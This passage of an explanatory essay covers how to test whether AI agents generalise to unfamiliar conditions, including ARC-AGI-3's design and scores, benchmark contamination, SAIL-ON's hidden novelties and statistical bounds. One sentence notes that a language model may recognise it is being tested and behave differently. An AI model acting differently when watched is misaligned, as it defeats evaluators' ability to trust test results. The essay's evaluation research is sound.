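Chen and colleagues also show how little a test on new problems from the same benchmark can reveal. They trained one model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then gave both the test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7B models scored 74.04 and 74.00 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that the test can't separate general skill from fitting the benchmark. But good generalisation within one distribution would produce the same result, so the scores mainly show that a test also needs problems less like the training ones.

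A tester who can't prove that a rule is new to a model can choose one that contradicts what the model has almost certainly read. Chen and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems with false rules, such as a different order of operations, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the stated rule. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent. In one example, it still used the ordinary order of operations. Chen and colleagues tested only models already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether that training caused the problem.

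### Games without instructions

The remaining option is to build worlds unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning, released 135 games of this kind in March 2026. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes their design.

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go". They rely only on ideas people learn very early, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide. Nothing moves until the agent acts. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas introduced in earlier ones.

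The designers also had to avoid building the same game twice. They compared two games by checking whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions together:

length of the joint program ≤ ½ × (length of solution A + length of solution B)

If such a program exists, they treat the games as probably too alike, because a short joint program means the games share most of their logic.

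Very similar games can still count as distinct under this threshold. Suppose two games each have a 300-line solution, and 270 of those lines are identical. A joint program needs 330 lines, which is only 45 percent shorter than the 600 lines of the two separate solutions, so the games count as distinct. A joint program also solves each game, so if both separate solutions are already as short as possible, it can't be shorter than the longer one. The test then rejects a pair only when all three programs are the same length, which makes it a check against near-copies. It also compares the games only with one another, so it can't show that a game is new to a particular language model.

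To check that humans could solve the games, the Foundation had ten members of the public try each one. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first encounter.

The score for a completed level compares the agent with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25 percent. A cap limits the credit for taking fewer than h actions. Later levels count for more, and a level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

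### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Any completed level scores at least 4 percent, however slowly the model plays, because the Foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions. The models therefore scored so low because they completed very few levels.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the Foundation's analysis of 160 runs by two models from spring 2026. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Sokoban. GPT-5.5, for example, took one game for Breakout because of a loose visual resemblance and wasted its actions following the wrong rules.

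By December 2026, the best score had reached 100 percent. The table shows selected scores in percent. The most recent is from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Provider's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
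| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In OpenAI's setup, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The choice of setup affected scores more than reasoning effort did. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's setup with reasoning effort set to none, and 62.7 percent in the standard setup with maximum effort.

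A low score in an unfamiliar world can come from lost memory rather than an inability to learn the rules. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra's score of 99.9 percent came from a different setup, so comparing it with Sol's 7.8 percent would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the setup.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts settings available to every customer but rejects software built for this benchmark. Such software can put a designer's knowledge of the games into the agent. With one such program, Opus 4.6 rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Neither game was among the three that the program's designers had targeted, so the example shows uneven transfer, although *ARC-AGI-3* treats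 it as evidence that such programs don't carry over to unseen games.

### Contamination by look-alike tasks

Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but it doesn't keep the type of game unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train a model on a whole type of task. The model generates new tasks in the style of the public examples, much as models already write whole environments as code. It then solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks. A secret test task may then closely resemble a training task, even though no one copied it.

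The Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which consisted of coloured-grid puzzles. Its evidence includes reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers with no mention of the benchmark or its colours, but it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the benchmark's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on material about the benchmark, but it doesn't show whether that material included generated look-alikes or how much it raised the score.

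For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so practice on copies of the public games should help less. But developers can still see the general format and generate other games that use it.

A second private benchmark can help detect this kind of preparation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness, a set of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning keeps private. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

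Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, but Witness can't identify what Anthropic used. The scoring could also explain part of the difference. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that goes from four times as many actions as a human to one and a half times as many improves its score from about 6 to 44 percent. A benchmark that only counts completed levels would show no change.

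The scores from September and December are strong evidence that frontier models can work out the rules of a new game in this format. In OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The scores are weaker evidence that models can do the same in a format for which nobody has made practice tasks. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

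A new format is no longer unfamiliar once developers can study it. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones.

### What action counts and wordless games leave out

One objection to ARC-AGI-3 is that its efficiency measure counts only actions in the game. An agent can reason for as long as its budget allows before each move, while the people in the study had about 20 minutes per game. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The Foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved. Counting actions makes sense where mistakes are harmful or irreversible, as they often are for a robot. It is less informative for tasks where actions are easy to try and thinking time is limited.

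Combining success and efficiency in one score also hides how an agent fails. An agent that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as humans scores 25 percent, and so does one that matches humans in a quarter of the games and completes nothing in the rest. Reporting completion separately from the number of actions would distinguish them.

The ban on language is well justified because it makes knowledge from books and websites less useful and lets the Foundation compare models with people who have no special training. But many language-model agents work with documents, websites and people, and may encounter a company's own terms or an unusual instruction. An agent could do well in wordless games and still misread such terms or instructions.

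The games also leave out some of the changes that earlier tests cover. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. The games can't test, for example, how an agent copes with noisy readings or with a world that changes while it is thinking. They could also miss the weakness that Xi and colleagues suspect in the model trained on BabyAI, dependence on a list of legal actions, because the agent receives such a list at every step (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

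## Why scores in unfamiliar conditions are hard to interpret

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 percent of episodes in its training conditions and 50 percent in new conditions. The agent may have generalised badly, but the new conditions may also be harder for every agent, some episodes may be impossible, or another training run of the same method might have scored 70 percent in the new conditions. Human scores can serve as a reference for puzzle games, but people can't usefully attempt tasks such as setting every motor of a walking robot many times a second.

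### Harder, impossible or only unfamiliar

One solution is to build a world around its best possible policy. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with worlds made only of numbers. By default, a state consists of eight numbers between 0 and 1, and an action of four. A randomly generated neural network, which the agent can't inspect, defines the right action a\* for each state. The score for an action is

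score = 1 − the average of |aᵢ − a\*ᵢ| over the numbers in the action

Choosing 0.5 for every number gives an average score of about 0.75, so the agent earns reward only for scoring higher. No state is impossible, and the tester knows exactly how far each action falls short.

The network also defines a correct action for states outside the range from 0 to 1. Pleiss and colleagues trained agents with PPO, SAC and TD3, then tested them in the training range and in five bands around it. The average score was 1.38 percent lower in the nearest band and 5.10 percent lower in the farthest, which reaches half a unit beyond the range. These losses matter more than they seem to, because an agent can score 0.75 by always taking the same action. An agent that drops from 0.95 to 0.90 has therefore lost a quarter of the advantage it had over that constant action in training.

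The test is also mild because errors can't build up as they do when a robot starts to topple. It scores single actions, and the next state is always back in the training range. Far outside that range, the correct actions may also move toward 0 or 1, and an agent that cuts off its outputs at those values can match them without much skill.

A more basic limit is that training can't determine the right answer outside the training range, because many functions agree with the hidden network inside that range but differ from it outside. A good score outside the range shows that the agent extrapolates similarly to the hidden network. This is little evidence of how the agent would handle an abrupt change, such as a key that stops working. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds leave out discontinuous dynamics and severe bottlenecks.

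Small gridworlds can include such abrupt changes and still have a best return that a program can calculate. The standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess for the value V of each state and repeats this update until the values settle:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of the sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The key room has at most 36 positions, 4 directions to face, 3 possibilities for what the agent holds and 2 for the door. That makes at most 864 states if the agent never puts a key down, so the calculation is almost instant. Running it before and after the key switch shows how much harder the room itself has become. The 16-cell version of TAPE has only 65,536 possible tapes, so an exact solution could replace the imperfect planner as a reference.

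But the number of states soon becomes too large to calculate the optimal return. Ten identical boxes on a 10-by-10 grid have about 17 trillion arrangements. The calculated return can also be an unfair standard, because the optimal policy goes straight to the blue key, while an agent that can't see the change has to try a key first. A fairer reference would be the best policy for an agent that doesn't know which key works.

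### Keeping only levels that some agent can pass

In larger worlds, a tester can show that a level is possible by finding an agent that passes it. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea in a filter called Multi-Policy Test Case Selection. The filter takes levels from any generator or failure search, runs a set of different agents on each, and calculates

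difficulty = 0 if all the agents fail, otherwise the share of agents that fail

With 15 agents, the highest possible difficulty is 14/15. The filter also groups levels by how much the agents' runs vary and how undecided the agents are at the start, then keeps only the hardest level in each group. In Space Invaders, agents encountered about 31 different observations per level on the resulting levels, compared with 2.3 on the 2,500 hardest levels overall.

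Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 PPO agents on each of four simplified Atari games. They used 15 strong agents for the filter and 20 others to judge its results. Each test started from an unusual game state, and an agent failed if its game ended within ten steps. In one experiment, the starting states came from MDPFuzz, which searched for failures of the best agent.

| Game | Failures confirmed as solvable | Failure rate of the 20 agents on levels chosen with one agent | Increase with 15 agents |
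|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74% | 42% | about 5 points |
| Breakout | 63% | 24% | about 17 points |
| Seaquest | 89% | 50% | about 10 points |
| Space Invaders | 38% | 88% | about 6 points |

In Space Invaders, up to 62 percent of the failures the search found may have occurred on impossible levels. In Breakout, by contrast, other agents could usually manage the levels where one agent failed.

A level that all 15 agents fail may still be solvable. If each agent independently has a 5 percent chance of passing a very hard level, there is a 46 percent chance that all 15 will fail and the filter will discard it. Agents trained in the same way also tend to share weaknesses, so the filter can remove the levels that would reveal them. Adding agents trained by other methods, or directly in the changed conditions, would help.

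Luck can cause the opposite error. Each test fixes the game's random events in advance, so a pass shows only that some sequence of moves works against those particular events. If an enemy appears on a random side, one agent may survive because it happened to move the other way. The filter favours levels that nearly every agent fails, and in some of these the only pass may be due to luck. Rerunning each chosen level with different random events would identify these cases.

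### Distance without a common unit

Even when every level is possible, a score is hard to interpret without knowing how far the conditions are from training. For the bands around the training range, Pleiss and colleagues use the number that lies farthest outside:

distance = 2 × the maximum over i of |sᵢ − 0.5| − 1

A state with one number at 1.1 and seven at 0.5 has a distance of 0.2. A state with all eight numbers at 1.1 has the same distance, although it is probably much less familiar. Adding up the departures would separate the two states, but it could give one large departure the same distance as several small ones. With physical quantities, the tester must also decide how large a change in friction is equivalent to a given change in gravity.

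The number of changes to an environment doesn't reliably indicate how much they affect the best strategy. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* gives an example from Monopoly, where a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue properties. If Boardwalk alone becomes lime green, a new colour, a player can build on it without owning Park Place, which changes the best strategy. If both become lime green, the best strategy stays the same, even though more of the board has changed.

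Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, found a similar effect by experiment. Five agents had learned to manage a simulated power system together. Replacing one or two with agents trained in another group did little harm, while replacing three did a lot. But replacing one with an untrained agent did more harm than replacing three with agents trained in another group.

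A small change in a parameter can also have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. Chadwick and colleagues consider the case of an agent whose model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 kilometres. They call a missile that flies 51 kilometres technically novel but probably unimportant. For a jet whose route passes 50.5 kilometres from the launcher, however, the extra kilometre could determine whether the jet survives.

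*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* proposes to measure the complexity of whole environments instead. Intrinsic complexity covers the things in the environment and the possible routes to the goal, and doesn't depend on the agent under test. Extrinsic complexity covers the agent's skills, plans and goals. The paper suggests measuring how many states, actions or features there are, how rare successful routes are, and how varied the situations are.

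Novelty and difficulty can move in opposite directions. A boulder adds a new type of object to a maze, but if it blocks a wrong turning, the maze becomes easier to solve. Difficulty also depends on the agent's body, since a large rock is an obstacle for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a robot bulldozer. Any single number that combines novelty and difficulty therefore depends on how the tester weights them, and the right weights differ between agents.

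One of the paper's measures is the size of the smallest agent that can do the task. In CartPole, this is the number of layers a DQN agent's network needs when the agent trains under one gravity and is tested under another. Stronger gravity generally required more layers than weaker gravity, so an increase in gravity was generally more demanding than an equal decrease.

Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, look back on the SAIL-ON programme and conclude that there is still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. A workable substitute is to report the size of the change together with the average performance loss of a fixed group of reference agents. The tested agent's own loss can't be used to measure the size of the change, because a graph of one against the other would plot the loss against itself.

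### Averages that hide a reversal

An average over many changes can hide the one that matters most. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results for a Monopoly agent that an independent SAIL-ON team tested on nine sets of novelties, and compares the agent with its best competitor. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Condition | Agent | Best competitor |
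|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Average over the nine sets | 69.6 | 57.5 |
| New classes of object, hard | 28.9 | 43.2 |

The agent led in eight of the nine sets, so its average is well ahead. But someone who expected new kinds of object would have reason to choose the competitor that led in the ninth. The agent detected these hard novelties in 48 percent of trials, compared with 24 percent for the best competing detector, but better detection didn't produce more wins. Scoring the worst part of a suite separately would have exposed the weakness.

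### Chance in training and testing

Chance differences between training runs can also change how methods rank. Suppose method A's agents score 0.05 higher than method B's on average, and scores vary between runs of either method with a standard deviation of 0.10. With three runs per method, method B will have the higher mean score about 27 percent of the time. This falls to 21 percent with five runs per method and 6 percent with 20.

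More test levels don't solve this problem. If S agents all play the same L levels, the variance of their average score is roughly

σ²(runs)/S + σ²(levels)/L + σ²(remaining)/(S × L)

With five runs and 1,000 levels, a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs contributes an error of about 0.045, while a standard deviation of 0.30 between levels contributes only about 0.009. Doubling the number of levels would therefore hardly change the total error.

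A tester can estimate both sources of error by resampling, a method statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. Draw S training runs at random from the S available, allowing repeats.
2. Draw L levels from the L available in the same way.
3. Average the scores of the drawn runs on the drawn levels.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

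To compare two methods, the tester runs both on the same sampled levels and records the difference in their scores. The tester skips step 1 when judging one finished agent, because other training runs don't affect how that agent will behave.

Resampling can't make up for having too few runs. With three runs, step 1 can produce only ten different combinations, and the resulting interval is usually too narrow. Fujimoto and colleagues use ten runs by default, following earlier advice. If the levels cover only a few kinds of novelty, resampling them also can't show how the agent would perform on another kind.

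### Performance over time after a change

Even a precise average can hide a decline. Fujimoto and colleagues imagine three agents that all average a return of 10 while conditions get steadily worse. One agent's return stays level, another's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest but ends lowest. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the return in each episode.

When the tester controls the change, they run the same agent twice with the same random seeds, once with the change and once without. If the change comes at episode T, its total effect is

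effect = the sum over episodes t ≥ T of (return with the change − return without it)

In a deterministic simulator, a run with a change and a run without it are identical until the change occurs, so the change must cause any later difference. When the tester can't control the change, Fujimoto and colleagues fit a trend to past returns and forecast the returns of the next 100 episodes, with a range that should contain 99 percent of them.

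Both methods were tested on Atari agents by altering the images to mislead them. When the attack was constant after the halfway point, PPO agents generally lost at least as much as agents trained with A2C. When attacks came at random, the forecasts were usually better for PPO, but the difference was clear only in Pong.

The two results can both be right because they measure different things. PPO agents scored higher before the attacks, so their scores had further to fall. An agent that falls from 20 to 12 loses more than one that falls from 5 to 3, but it still scores four times as much. Choosing the agent with the smaller cumulative loss, as proposed, would mean choosing the weaker agent here, so a report needs to include both the loss and the remaining score.

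Forecasts are less convincing for a trained agent that has stopped learning and faces random attacks at a constant rate. Its returns have no underlying trend, so the forecast mostly extends recent noise. Plotting returns over time is more useful when the agent keeps learning or the change in conditions grows.

### How SAIL-ON kept its novelties secret

All these precautions fail if developers prepare an agent for the specific changes in a test. Holder and colleagues explain that SAIL-ON, which ran from 2019 to 2023, therefore put a firewall between its ten design teams and its six evaluation teams. The agents also had to work in several environments, which made it harder to tailor them to one game.

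*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes how evaluators tested agents in Monopoly. They published an example novelty generator for practice but kept the one used for testing secret, along with most of its 45 to 50 novelties. Each test was a series of games in which a novelty appeared at a point unknown to the developers and then stayed. Between rounds, the evaluators released a few novelties and used unreleased ones for the next round. They trusted developers to follow the rule that agents should not detect novelties through clues in the software.

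The evaluators who tested Thai and colleagues' agent knew nothing about its design, so they couldn't choose novelties that targeted its weaknesses.

In an early test, the agent in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) detected 73.8 percent of the novelties and raised no false alarms. The evaluators didn't reveal which novelties it had missed, so its developers couldn't tune it to them. Its win rate didn't always drop when it missed a novelty, which suggests that some of the missed novelties required no change of strategy.

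In a later test, Thai and colleagues' agent faced more than 60 novelties and detected all of them except in the hard relation set, where it detected 80 percent. Some of those novelties appear only after a particular action. For example, one appeared only when a player owned all the green properties, which are expensive, and the agent might never own them all during a test. The rise from 73.8 percent in the earlier test doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different novelties and the later developers could have learned from released examples.

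The programme measured performance after a change in two ways:

NRP = agent's score after the change / baseline agent's score before it

PTI = agent's score after the change / (agent's score after it + baseline agent's score after it)

The baseline is a strong agent with no special means of handling novelty. Suppose a change in the environment makes winning easier and raises the win rates of both the tested agent and the baseline from 65 to 90 percent. NRP is then 1.38, which could be mistaken for skill at handling novelty, but PTI is 0.5, which correctly indicates that the tested agent has no advantage over the baseline.

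Thai and colleagues report NRP, but their figures don't show whether adaptation helped. The implied win rates before any novelty range from 79 to 98 percent across the nine sets, although the agent was playing ordinary Monopoly each time, while the average change after a novelty was never more than 7 points. A separate test by the same team is better evidence, although the team could know the novelties in that test. Their planner won 82 to 90 percent of games with its novelty-handling parts and 68 to 76 percent without them.

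Looking back on the whole programme, Holder and colleagues conclude that performing well after a change didn't directly depend on detecting it accurately. Some agents did well without adapting because their approach didn't rely on what had changed. Identifying the type of novelty also did little to help agents adapt.

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviewers struggle to verify results when the tests are secret. One remedy is to publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden files beforehand and the files themselves after the final round, so that anyone can check that the evaluators didn't alter them. Hidden novelties can still be of a familiar type. SAIL-ON's developers knew the games and the categories of novelty, much as developers can study the format of a puzzle benchmark whose test games are private.

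### What a passed suite licenses

The rule of thumb for random testing also works in reverse. If a tester draws N levels at random from a stated distribution and the agent passes all of them, its failure rate on that distribution is, with 95 percent confidence, at most

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N

After 300 passes, b is 1 percent. If the agent fails three of the 300 levels, the bound rises to about 2.6 percent.

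The claim holds only if the levels are drawn independently and nobody has tuned the agent to them. A hand-picked list of levels gives no such bound, however long it is. Choosing the agent after seeing the results also weakens the claim. If ten agents each fail 1 percent of levels and each takes its own test of 300 levels, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one passes every level. The tester can avoid this problem by testing the chosen agent again on new levels.

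When a claim is about how an agent will handle new novelties, the sample size N is the number of novelties it was tested on, not the number of games it played. If an agent copes with all 50 novelties in a test, playing 100 games with each, N is 50 rather than 5,000. The 95 percent upper bound b on its chance of failing on another novelty from the same generator is then 5.8 percent. The test gives no bound for novelties from a different generator.

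The bound applies to real use only to the extent that the suite covers the conditions found there. If real use has the same conditions in different proportions, and none is more than c times as common as in the suite, the failure rate is at most c times the bound. For example, if night driving makes up 10 percent of the test and 50 percent of real use, c is 5 and a bound of 1 percent becomes 5 percent.

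Now suppose that a share w of real situations lies outside the suite altogether, while the rest occur in the same proportions as in the test. The agent might fail all of the situations outside, so the only guaranteed limit is

overall failure rate ≤ (1 − w) × b + w

With b at 1 percent and w at 5 percent, the limit is about 6 percent. A million more passes on the same kinds of level could not bring it below 5 percent. Testers can get below that only by adding kinds of condition that the suite lacks, and they can't measure w for conditions that nobody has thought of.
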